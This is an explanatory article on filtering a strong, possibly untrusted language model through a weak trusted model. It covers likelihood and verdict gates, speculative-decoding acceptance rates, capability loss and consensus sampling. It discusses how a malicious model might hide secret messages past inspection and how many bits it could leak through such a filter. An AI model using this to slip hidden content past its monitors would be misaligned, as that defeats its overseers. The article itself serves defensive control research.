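# How much capability is lost when a weak trusted model filters a strong model's samples

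## What does it mean for a weak model to filter a strong one?

Filtering a strong model with a weak one is a way to use a language model that people do not fully trust. The strong model, or generator, writes text. A smaller and less capable model, called the weak model or reference, selects which parts of that text get through, using a rule called the gate. This makes sense when people have better grounds for trusting the weak model than the strong one. However, the gate discards good text along with bad, filtering takes time, and what gets through may be worse than what the strong model would have written alone.

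Copyright is one reason to filter a strong model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A company that wants this model's fluency without its memorised novels could filter it through a second model trained only on text that anyone may reuse.

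*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and used it to train two such models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They perform about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 at the same size. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for limiting a strong model token by token, added TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters.

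### How one model scores another's text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

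p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

From here on, p is the strong model's distribution and q the weak model's.

A passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 100 tokens, the probability is 0.0027%. They therefore treat even 0.1% for an exact 50-token passage as evidence that the model has memorised it.

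A model writes slowly because it must produce each token before it can compute the next. When it scores a finished text, every token is already there, so a single run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities at all positions at once (researchers call this teacher forcing). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, observed that scoring a short continuation in parallel takes about as long as sampling one token. A weak model can therefore check a stretch of the strong model's text much faster than it could write one. However, comparing the two models' token probabilities directly requires them to split text into the same tokens. Comma and Llama split text differently, so He and colleagues gave TinyComma the Llama 3.1 vocabulary.

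### The choices that define a gate

A likelihood gate uses the probability that the weak model gives to the proposed text, usually compared with the strong model's. In a verdict gate, the weak model reads the text and judges whether it is acceptable. The two gates can disagree sharply. The weak model gives a tiny probability to a clever proof it would almost never have written, even if it could follow every step on reading it. This is the main reason to hope that verdict gates lose less capability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that much research on supervising capable systems relies on evaluation being easier than generation.

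However, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, stress that some harms are provably undetectable by inspection, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking image. Probabilities can still expose the message, because the model that encoded it gives that exact image a much higher probability than other models do. A generative model can routinely calculate how likely it was to produce a given image, but Kalai observed in a talk of the same title that nobody shown a drawing of a cat could say how likely they were to have produced that exact drawing.

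The gate also needs a unit, which can be a single token, a block of several tokens or a whole answer. *ProVe* (2026) uses blocks. Its small verifier scores each proposed block in one pass and checks only that the continuation is locally plausible. Larger units give the gate more context, but each rejection wastes more work, and a likelihood gate becomes far stricter. If the weak model assigns every token of a 200-token answer a probability just 10% lower than the strong model does, the whole answer is more than a billion times less likely under the weak model. The acceptance rate, meaning the probability that one proposal passes the gate, is therefore meaningless without knowing whether it is per token or per answer.

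After a rejection, the strong model can try again, up to some retry limit R. Retrying takes time and gives bad text another chance to pass the filter. Alternatively, the weak model can write the missing piece itself, at its own level of quality, or the system can abstain and return nothing. These options are often combined. For example, consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, retries up to R times and then abstains.

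### Why anyone would accept the cost

In the copyright case, a model is trusted because of its training data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bases a guarantee on this by comparing a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. If each output is at most 2ᵏ times as likely under the model as under the safe model, then the same limit holds for any set of outputs, including all those that closely resemble the work. This limit is a divergence budget of k bits.

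To see why it helps, suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage from a novel a probability of one in ten. It then reproduces the passage with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. A budget of 20 bits allows about a million times that probability, or 10⁻⁴⁴, which is still negligible.

The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, for instance by someone who sends many prompts. The training data may also include protected works that someone reposted under a free licence. Kandpal and colleagues warn of this "license laundering" and cannot rule out that some such text got into their collection.

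Outside copyright, the reasons to trust a weak model are usually less rigorous. It may lack the ability to do the harm feared from the strong one. A model that cannot write a subtle security hole is unlikely to be planning one, though it may also fail to recognise one. Or it may be an older model that many people have tested and used for years, so its faults have had time to appear. Neither reason gives a number like the 10⁻⁵⁰ above.

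Kalai and colleagues accept that a gate will discard some superior outputs. They regard this loss as inherent because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that turned out to contain a deliberate NSA backdoor.

### Comparing two distributions

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The strong model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the weak model 60% of the time.

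| Answer | Strong model, p | Weak model, q | Smaller of the two | Density ratio, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The density ratio for an answer is the strong model's probability of producing it divided by the weak model's. The overlap is found by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer and adding these up, which here gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, here (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, and it equals one minus the overlap.

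KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the strong model's answers. Here it is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Unlike overlap, KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and averaging ln(q/p) over the weak model's answers gives about 0.31 nats. Two identical models have an overlap of 1 and a KL divergence of 0, while two models with no output in common have an overlap of 0 and an infinite KL divergence.

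### Rejection sampling and speculative decoding

Rejection sampling draws from a target distribution using samples from another. Here the samples come from the strong model's distribution, p, and the target is the weak model's distribution, q. M is the largest value of q/p over all answers. The filter accepts each answer from the strong model with probability q/(M × p), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted answers follow q exactly, and on average one proposal in M passes. A single answer with a very high q/p therefore lowers the acceptance rate for all the others. In the example, M is 4 because the weak model is four times as likely as the strong model to give the wrong answer, so the filter accepts every wrong answer and, on average, one right answer in six.

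Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) found a less wasteful rule while trying to speed up generation, and described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large target model scores them all in one parallel pass. Going from left to right, the procedure accepts each token with probability min(1, target/draft), where "target" and "draft" are the probabilities the two models give that token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, target − draft), which covers the tokens the draft model proposes too rarely. If every token passes, the target model supplies one more. The resulting text has exactly the target model's distribution. In one of the paper's examples, generating a 38-token sentence took only nine runs of the large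 model. More recent systems, such as the one in *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026), keep the same accept rule.

The probability that a drafted token passes equals the overlap of the two models at that point in the text. That makes the literature on speculative decoding useful here, even though its roles are the wrong way round. In a filter the strong model drafts and the weak model is the target, so the accept rule becomes min(1, q/p), and the overlap stays the same. (Leviathan and colleagues write p for the target, so their formulas need the letters exchanged.)

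Swapping the roles changes the output. In the example, right answers pass two times in three and wrong answers always pass. When an answer is rejected, its replacement is always wrong, because wrong answers are the only ones the weak model gives more often than the strong one. The output is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as the weak model alone, so using the strong model doesn't improve accuracy.

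Under the same accept rule, the result depends on what the system does after a rejection. If the strong model retries until something passes, the output is right about 86% of the time (0.6/0.7). If the system tries only once and abstains after a rejection, it returns a right answer 60% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time and nothing 30% of the time.

### Measuring the capability lost

A natural scale for the loss runs from the weak model's score to the strong model's:

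share of the gap kept = (gated score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score)

An abstention counts as a failure. The share is 1 when the filtered system does as well as the strong model alone and 0 when it does no better than the weak model. It can also be negative. Burns and colleagues introduced this ratio as "performance gap recovered" for a different kind of experiment, training strong models on labels from weak ones. In the two-answer example, replacing rejected answers with the weak model's keeps none of the gap, and retrying without limit keeps about 86% of it. Abstaining after one rejected attempt also scores 0, although it cuts wrong answers from the weak model's 40% to 10%. The error rate therefore also matters to anyone who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

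The share also doesn't show how large the gap is, so it should be reported with the drop in points from the strong model's score. Keeping 90% of the gap means losing 5 points if the strong model leads by 50, and 0.2 points if it leads by 2. With almost no lead, the ratio is mostly noise. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments of Burns and colleagues with open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because the weak model, the strong model and the weakly trained one all scored above 0.999 out of 1. If the weak model beats the strong one, the ratio is invalid, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead, because differences in the ratio across weak models gave no meaningful insight.

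A high share on one pair of models may not carry over to another, either. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that raise this share on two small models, chosen partly because the gap between them was substantial. One method reached 0.78 on that pair. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

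## How often does a weak model accept what a strong model writes?

A weak model usually accepts at least half of the tokens a strong model writes, and more than 90% if the two are closely related. It accepts whole answers much less often, because small disagreements multiply over hundreds of tokens. Nearly all the evidence comes from speculative decoding, where the small model writes and the large one checks, but most of it also applies when the small model checks the large one.

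### The acceptance rate for one token

Take the accept rule of speculative decoding with the roles reversed. At some point in the text, the strong model proposes token x with probability p(x), and the gate accepts it with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). Multiplying the two gives q(x) if the weak model finds the token less likely than the strong model does, and p(x) otherwise. Either way, the result is the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate per token, α:

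α = Σ p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

This sum is the overlap, which equals one minus the total variation distance. Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* that acceptance falls linearly with this distance, by one percentage point for each percentage point of distance.

No other rule can accept single tokens more often and still reproduce the weak model's distribution exactly. *Trees from Marginals* (Oda, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit to a theorem about the best possible matching of two distributions. Plain rejection sampling also reproduces the weak model's distribution, but it accepts fewer proposals. A gate's acceptance rate can exceed the overlap between the two models' distributions only if its output departs from the weak model's distribution, and the output must depart from it anyway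 to keep any of the strong model's advantage.

Swapping p and q leaves the sum unchanged, which Leviathan and colleagues state as a corollary. So if a large model would accept 70% of a small model's tokens at some point in a text, the small model would accept the same share of the large model's tokens there.

The symmetry holds only for a fixed prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text so far. Published rates are averages over many prefixes, which in speculative decoding come from the large model. Leviathan and colleagues, for instance, averaged over 10,000 tokens that the large model generated. In a filter that replaces rejected tokens with the weak model's, the finished text follows the weak model's distribution, and so do the prefixes. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines average acceptance over a distribution of prefixes, which depends on the prompts, the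 target model's random choices and where rejections occur.

The difference could be large. Suppose two models have an overlap of 1 after an ordinary opening sentence but only 0.5 after an unusual one. If the strong model writes the ordinary opening 90% of the time and the weak model 50% of the time, the average overlap after the opening is 0.95 on the strong model's text and 0.75 on the weak model's.

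### Rates measured on real pairs

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model samples from its unmodified distribution. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and at 0 the model always takes its top token, which is called greedy decoding. For several pairs of Google models, Leviathan and colleagues measured the overlap between the two models' distributions at temperature 1 and how often both models had the same top token at temperature 0.

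| Large model | Small model | Task | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, 11B | T5-small, 77M | Translation | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| T5-XXL, 11B | T5-large, 800M | Translation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL, 11B | T5-small, 77M | Summarising news | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| T5-XXL, 11B | T5-large, 800M | Summarising news | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LaMDA, 137B | LaMDA, 100M | Dialogue | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| LaMDA, 137B | LaMDA, 8B | Dialogue | 0.75 | 0.74 |

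The overlap rises slowly as the small model grows. Making the smaller LaMDA 80 times bigger raised it from 0.57 to 0.74. Even a bigram model, a lookup table that predicts each token from the one before, had an overlap of 0.19 with T5-XXL on translation, because some tokens are so predictable that matching the larger model on them takes almost no ability.

Chen and colleagues also found that acceptance depends on the task. They paired Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, with a 4-billion-parameter drafter trained on the same data. Speculative decoding helped more with Python problems than with summaries. They suspect this is because code has many stock phrases, such as the opening of a standard loop, that a small model can easily predict.

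Figures from 2026 cover a wider range. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, paired the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 50 prompts from each of four tasks. Average acceptance was 0.565 for chat, 0.538 for code, 0.532 for arithmetic word problems and 0.518 for algebra. (These are averages over the small model's top-ranked candidates, not over tokens drawn at random, so they are not exact overlaps.)

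Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, found far closer agreement on 500 competition maths problems. The large model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family proposed five tokens at a time, the large model accepted 3.94 of them on average. It accepted only 2.67 from a general-purpose Qwen model, also with 1.5 billion parameters. If every token had the same chance of acceptance, the per-token rates would be about 0.92 and 0.80. Neither small model had trained on the 7B model's output, but the small DeepSeek model and the 7B model had both learned from the same larger DeepSeek model.

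Algebra had the lowest rate in Abdellatif's study, while Meng's sibling models reached 0.92 on maths, so the choice of models seems to matter much more than the task. A sibling will accept the most, but it shares much of the strong model's training and perhaps the faults that made people distrust the strong model. A model trained separately, such as one restricted to openly licensed text, will probably accept less. Fan and colleagues describe off-the-shelf drafters in general as poorly aligned with their targets, which leads to low acceptance rates. *AngelSpec* (2026) raised average acceptance over three drafted tokens from 52.8% to 66.4% by training the drafter on the target's output.

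#### Temperature and top-token agreement

The effect of temperature depends on what the acceptance rate measures. For Meng's siblings, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the overlap only from 0.927 to 0.915, but it lowered the share of proposed tokens that matched the large model's top choice from 0.917 to 0.836. The two measures differ most when two tokens are nearly tied. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the overlap is 0.98 even though the models' top tokens differ.

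Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, calculated the smallest KL divergence at which two models can disagree on the most likely token. If the target model splits its probability 51–49 between two tokens, the minimum is about 0.0002 nats, and for a 90–10 split it is 0.37 nats. However confident the target model is, a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, can be enough.

Other published acceptance rates measure neither quantity. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) notes that when the drafter is greedy and the target is not, acceptance depends on the probability the target gives to the drafter's top token. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that when the target is greedy and the drafter is not, acceptance equals the probability the drafter gives to the target's top token. The standard accept rule measures the overlap between the two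 models only when both sample at the same temperature. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both models' temperatures are known.

#### Where the models disagree

Models probably disagree most when there are many reasonable ways to continue a text. Entropy measures this openness, and it is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across ten benchmarks, *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* found that acceptance fell steeply as the target's entropy rose, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.86 for three models trained as drafters.

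Abdellatif found only a weak token-level correlation between entropy and acceptance (−0.15 to −0.20), and chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance. This is probably because entropy measures how spread out one model's predictions are, while acceptance depends on how closely two models' predictions match. Two identical models' predictions would overlap completely even if their entropy were high. Abdellatif suggests that in chat both models assign high probability to the same conversational filler, whereas in maths the small model often misses the number or symbol that the large model predicts with high confidence.

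Meng found the opposite pattern within maths solutions. Numbers and operators passed at least 93% of the time, even with the general-purpose Qwen model. The overlap was only 0.79 for the siblings and 0.44 for the less closely related pair at words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often signal that the model is about to reconsider its work. A gate that substitutes the weak model's choice at these words could change the reasoning as well as the wording. These words are rare, so a high average rate can hide the low overlap at them.

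### How many tokens pass in a row

Because speculative decoding stops at the first rejection, the number of tokens that pass in a row matters more than the total number that pass. If each token passes with probability α regardless of the others, the chance that the first i tokens all pass is αⁱ, and the chance that exactly i pass before a rejection is αⁱ(1 − α). Kumar and colleagues define α as the chance that a token passes given that all earlier tokens in the block have passed.

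Every round also yields one token from the target model. With blocks of k tokens, the expected number of tokens per round is therefore

1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − α)

With blocks of five, this gives 2.4 tokens for α = 0.6, 3.7 for α = 0.8 and 4.9 for α = 0.92. In the reversed arrangement, the weak model writes one of these tokens. Even with no limit on block length, at a per-token acceptance rate of 0.8 the strong model would write an average of four tokens before the weak model wrote one.

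The formula assumes that tokens pass or fail independently and all with the same probability. This causes little error over short blocks. For Meng's sibling models at a temperature of 0.6, the measured overlap of 0.922 predicts 4.94 tokens per round, and the actual average was 4.97. But acceptance probabilities are far from constant. In Abdellatif's data they average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the 0.50 that would result if every token were certain to pass or certain to fail. This clustering near 0 and 1 matters much more over a whole answer.

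### Agreement is not quality

Better writing does not necessarily get more tokens accepted. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, to check answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to chat questions, grade-school maths problems and Python exercises. Llama accepted an average of about two tokens of each answer before its first rejection. In one example, it rejected a correct answer after two words.

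GPT-4o is closed, so the researchers couldn't run the full procedure with its probabilities. They instead used greedy checking, in which a token passes only if it is Llama's top choice. They also counted from the start of each answer, where there are often many equally good ways to begin. The result shows that a capable model's answer can fail almost at once without containing a mistake, but because of these two choices it doesn't measure the per-token overlap between the two models.

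Human writing was accepted little more often. When Llama 405B was asked to summarise Wikipedia articles, it rejected a substantial proportion of the tokens in the summaries that Wikipedia's editors had written.

They also reversed the usual roles, so that Llama 405B wrote and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 checked, as when a weak model filters a strong one. The number of accepted tokens fell slightly, even though the text now came from the better model. On any fixed prefix, the two arrangements must accept equally often, whether the test is overlap or a matching top token, so the drop presumably comes from the different prefixes. The prefixes made little difference for this pair, which supports using published rates from the usual arrangement to estimate rates for the reversed one. But both are Llama models, and a less similar pair might behave differently.

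Acceptance measures how closely two models agree on what to write next. A mediocre model from the same family can therefore easily have a higher acceptance rate than an excellent model from another family. When Llama 8B drafted for Llama 405B with standard speculative decoding, the average accepted length was 6.3 tokens.

#### A head that judges tokens

Bachmann and colleagues wanted the large model to accept correct text even when it would have worded it differently. Asking it for a written verdict would have been too slow, and such verdicts usually concern complete answers, not fragments. But they noticed that a language model often reacts to a mistake in the text it is continuing. When they forced Llama 405B to begin an answer with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on with "just kidding, it's actually Paris". This suggested that the model's internal state after reading a wrong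 token already contains a sign of the error.

To read that sign, they added a judging head, a single linear layer that takes the model's internal state at each token and estimates whether the token is correct. They collected 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer from one of several models, and marked the mistake in each wrong answer by hand. Tokens before the mistake counted as correct and the mistaken ones as incorrect. They trained only the head, which had 16,400 parameters, in less than an hour and a half. Because correct tokens outnumbered incorrect ones by about 20 to 1, they gave the incorrect ones extra weight in training.

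A token now passes if either the head or the ordinary accept rule accepts it. With Llama 8B drafting for Llama 405B, the average accepted length rose from 6.3 tokens to 19.7, partly because the researchers could now usefully draft up to 25 tokens at a time. The head also accepted far more of GPT-4o's answers and the human summaries. Scores on maths, code, chat and multiple-choice tests were almost the same as Llama 405B's.

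Simply loosening the old test didn't work. When the researchers accepted any of the large model's five most likely tokens, scores were hardly better than the small model's alone. A wrong digit can easily be among those five, so a lenient probability threshold lets in errors along with harmless rewording.

When the head's training data contained no coding examples, the score on the Python exercises fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The small model alone scored 71.3%, so this still keeps about 60% of the large model's lead. There is also no longer a mathematical guarantee that the output follows the target model's distribution, so the quality of the text depends on the head's accuracy.

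The main gap in this evidence for a weak filter is that the 405B model was the judge, checking text from a much weaker model, from people, or from a model of roughly its own standard. The researchers had the 8B model check the 405B model's text only under the ordinary accept rule, not with a judging head. Their results show that a verdict gate can accept far more good text than a likelihood gate, but not that a weak model can supply the verdicts.

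### Why long answers rarely pass

Meng followed sampled solutions for up to 12,000 tokens and found that the per-token acceptance rate did not decline as the text grew. The overlap was slightly higher in the second half of each solution, by 0.01 for the siblings and 0.03 for the other pair. Earlier reports of a decline involved drafters trained on texts much shorter than the answers they had to draft.

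A gate that requires every token to pass is less likely to accept longer answers. If each token independently passes with probability 0.92, a 100-token answer passes about once in 4,200 attempts.

The same average per-token acceptance rate of 0.92 can also produce very different outcomes. Suppose half of all answers are easy, with a per-token rate of 0.99, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.85. The average is 0.92, and 18% of 100-token answers pass, nearly all of them easy ones. Now suppose instead that in every answer 90 tokens are certain to pass and the other ten each have a 0.2 chance. The average is again 0.92, but an answer passes only about once in ten million attempts.

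#### Checking tokens separately or together

The gate could instead evaluate the whole answer and accept it with probability min(1, q(y)/p(y)), where p(y) and q(y) are the strong and weak models' probabilities for the complete text. This is more lenient. Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, and each token is independent of the others. If the strong model writes A 80% of the time and the weak model 60% of the time, the per-token overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

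| | Chance that a 100-token answer passes |
|---|---|
| Every token must pass separately | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The gate checks the whole answer at once | 0.026 |

The difference comes from the Bs. A typical answer from the strong model has 80 As and 20 Bs. Checked separately, each A passes with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each B always passes because the weak model gives B a higher probability than the strong model does. The whole answer therefore passes with probability 0.75⁸⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰. The weak model's higher probability for B doesn't offset its lower probability for A, because an acceptance probability can't exceed 1.

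When the gate checks the whole answer, that preference counts. Each B doubles the ratio q/p, so 20 of them multiply it by about a million. The same answer now passes with probability 0.75⁸⁰ × 2²⁰, or about one in 9,400. Block verification, a newer method for speculative decoding that Oda and colleagues describe, uses the same effect by matching the two models' distributions over sequences of tokens.

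Even so, a typical strong answer almost never gets through. Most of the 0.026 comes from unusual answers with far fewer As than the strong model normally writes. An answer with 70 As or fewer always passes, but the strong model writes one only about 1% of the time. The gate mainly accepts answers from the strong model that look like something the weak model could have written.

#### Bounds on the overlap of whole answers

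For n independent tokens with the same distributions throughout, the overlap of whole answers lies between two simple limits:

αⁿ ≤ Σ min(p(y), q(y)) ≤ (Σ √(p(x)q(x)))ⁿ

The middle sum runs over all possible answers y, and the one on the right runs over single tokens x. The lower limit holds because the smaller of the two models' probabilities for an answer is a product of token probabilities, each at least as large as the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that token. The smaller answer probability is therefore at least the product of the smaller token probabilities, and summing that product over all answers gives αⁿ.

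The upper limit holds because the smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the square root of their product. Summing √(p(y)q(y)) over all n-token answers gives the single-token sum raised to the nth power. In the two-token language, that single-token sum, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is √0.48 + √0.08, or about 0.976, so the upper limit for 100 tokens is 0.085.

The coefficient equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical. Otherwise it is below 1, and its nth power shrinks exponentially as n grows. Checking the whole answer at once instead of token by token therefore slows the decline but cannot stop it. At 1,000 tokens, the overlap in the two-token language is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, while the chance that every token passes separately is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

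Per-token acceptance alone is a poor guide to how fast the overlap falls as answers get longer. The per-token Bhattacharyya coefficient is at most √(1 − (1 − α)²), which is 0.9968 for α = 0.92. If every token has an overlap of 0.92, the overlap of whole 100-token answers could therefore be as low as 0.0002, and this bound allows it to be as high as 0.73. At 1,000 tokens the upper limit is 0.04.

In real text, the overlap between the two models shrinks with the number of places where they would choose differently and with how strongly they disagree there. Tokens on which they agree completely don't reduce it, so a long answer that mostly copies from the prompt could pass more easily than a short one with several open choices.

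## How much of the strong model's ability can pass a likelihood gate?

A likelihood gate favours answers the weak model could have written itself. If the gate examines up to R proposals, the system is right at most as often as the weak model would be with R attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best one. The strong model can therefore help on tasks the weak model occasionally solves, but hardly at all on tasks it almost never solves.

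### One example under several rules

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The strong model gives the right answer 80% of the time and the weak model 10% of the time. Under the accept rule min(1, q/p), a right answer passes one time in eight (0.1/0.8), while a wrong answer always passes because the weak model gives it more often than the strong one does. On each try, the gate lets through a right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 0.3, which is also the overlap.

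| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Weak model alone | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Speculative decoding, weak model as target | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| One try, then abstain | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Three tries, then abstain | 21.9% | 43.8% | 34.3% |
| Retry without limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

As in the earlier example, speculative decoding loses all of the strong model's extra ability. With three tries, there is a 34.3% chance (0.7³) that no answer passes, and a third of the answers that do pass are right. Even unlimited retries preserve only a third of the gap between the two models, compared with about 86% when the weak model was right 60% of the time.

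A rule that looks stricter can do worse than the weak model alone. Suppose the gate accepts an answer only if its density ratio is below some threshold. The right answer's ratio is 8, so with any threshold under 8 the gate rejects every right answer and the system returns only wrong ones, while with any threshold above 8 the gate accepts every answer.

### What R tries can add

As with single tokens, one try returns answer y with probability min(p(y), q(y)), which is never more than q(y). With R tries,

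P(system returns y) ≤ R × q(y)

As with the copyright budget, the same limit then holds for any set of answers. It applies both to the set of all texts that contain a hidden message and to the set of all correct solutions to a problem, so the inequality restricts ability by the same factor as harm.

The exact probability is only slightly more complicated. If Z is the acceptance rate for one try, the system reaches the second try with probability 1 − Z, the third with probability (1 − Z)², and so on. Summing over the tries gives

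P(system returns y) = min(p(y), q(y)) × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z

The last factor is at most R and at most 1/Z. In the example it is 2.19 for three tries and 3.33 for unlimited retries, which raises the weak model's 10% to 21.9% and 33.3%. Without a retry limit, only the 1/Z bound applies, and it loosens as the two models diverge. If one proposal in a million passes, an answer can become up to a million times more likely than under the weak model.

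The chance of getting a correct answer within R tries also has a tighter limit. If the weak model answers correctly with probability c, each try returns a correct answer with probability at most c. The chance that at least one of R tries does so is therefore at most 1 − (1 − c)ᴿ, which is the weak model's pass@R. If the weak model succeeds 1% of the time, the gated system can succeed at most 9.6% of the time with R = 10 and 63.4% with R = 100, however good the strong model is. In the two-answer example, the weak model's pass@3 is 27.1%, and the gated system reaches 21.9%.

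#### Swapping the writer and the filter

A lemma that Kalai and colleagues prove for consensus sampling explains this cap. In the case of one strong and one weak model, suppose the weak model writes R answers and the strong model filters them in order, accepting each answer y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)). The procedure returns the first accepted answer, or nothing if none is accepted. Each step returns y with probability q(y) × min(1, p(y)/q(y)), which is again min(p(y), q(y)), so the output has the same distribution whether the strong model writes and the weak one filters, or the other way round.

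In the swapped version, the strong model affects the output only by choosing one of the R answers or no answer. That choice carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10 and 6.7 bits for R = 100. Kalai and colleagues use this result to limit how much secret information a malicious model could leak. The same limit applies to useful information, so the strong model can pick the best of 100 weak proofs but cannot supply a step that all 100 lack.

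A weak model with a perfect checker would therefore do at least as well as the gated system for the same R. If a task has reliable automatic tests, as some programming tasks do, people could run the tests on R answers from the weak model instead. This kind of gate is useful mainly when the strong model can recognise good answers better than any checker people trust.

#### Why long answers fall short of the cap

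The weak model's success rate c counts correct answers in any wording, but the gate compares the probabilities of one exact text. Two models might each solve a problem half the time and still almost never write the same solution. If their overlap were 10⁻¹¹, about the limit for 1,000 tokens in the earlier two-token language, the gate would nearly always abstain, even after a million tries.

Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the answer's form is tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. A model that reasons at length before giving a short answer is a harder case. The gate could compare only the probabilities of the final answers, but computing these exactly requires summing over all the reasoning that could lead to each answer. Vyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with an image generator, where they could compute the probability of a whole sequence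 of intermediate images but could not easily compute the probability of the final image alone.

### Consensus sampling

The gate described so far assumes that people know which model to trust. Consensus sampling needs only the assumption that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. It works in rounds:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
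3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values, divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With two models and s = 1, each round returns y with probability min(p(y), q(y)). The output distribution is therefore the same as the gate's in the example, even though the weak model now generates half of the proposals.

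In general, Z is the sum over all answers of the average of the s smallest probabilities, and the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. For any set of harmful outputs, Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. They also bound the probability of abstention when most of the models are safe. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of at least 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50.

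Adding trusted models can increase the loss of ability. If we add a second copy of the weak model to the example and raise s to 2, the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.1 for the right answer and 0.55 for the wrong one. The acceptance rate rises from 0.3 to 0.65, but with unlimited retries the system's accuracy falls from 33.3% to 15.4%.

#### Optimal for safety, not for accuracy

Kalai and colleagues prove that any output distribution other than consensus sampling's must either abstain more often or allow a larger worst-case increase in risk. They measure this increase against every possible choice of s safe models, so with one strong and one weak model, the guarantee also covers the possibility that the strong model is the safe one. Someone who already trusts the weak model doesn't need that protection and can get more correct answers by giving it up.

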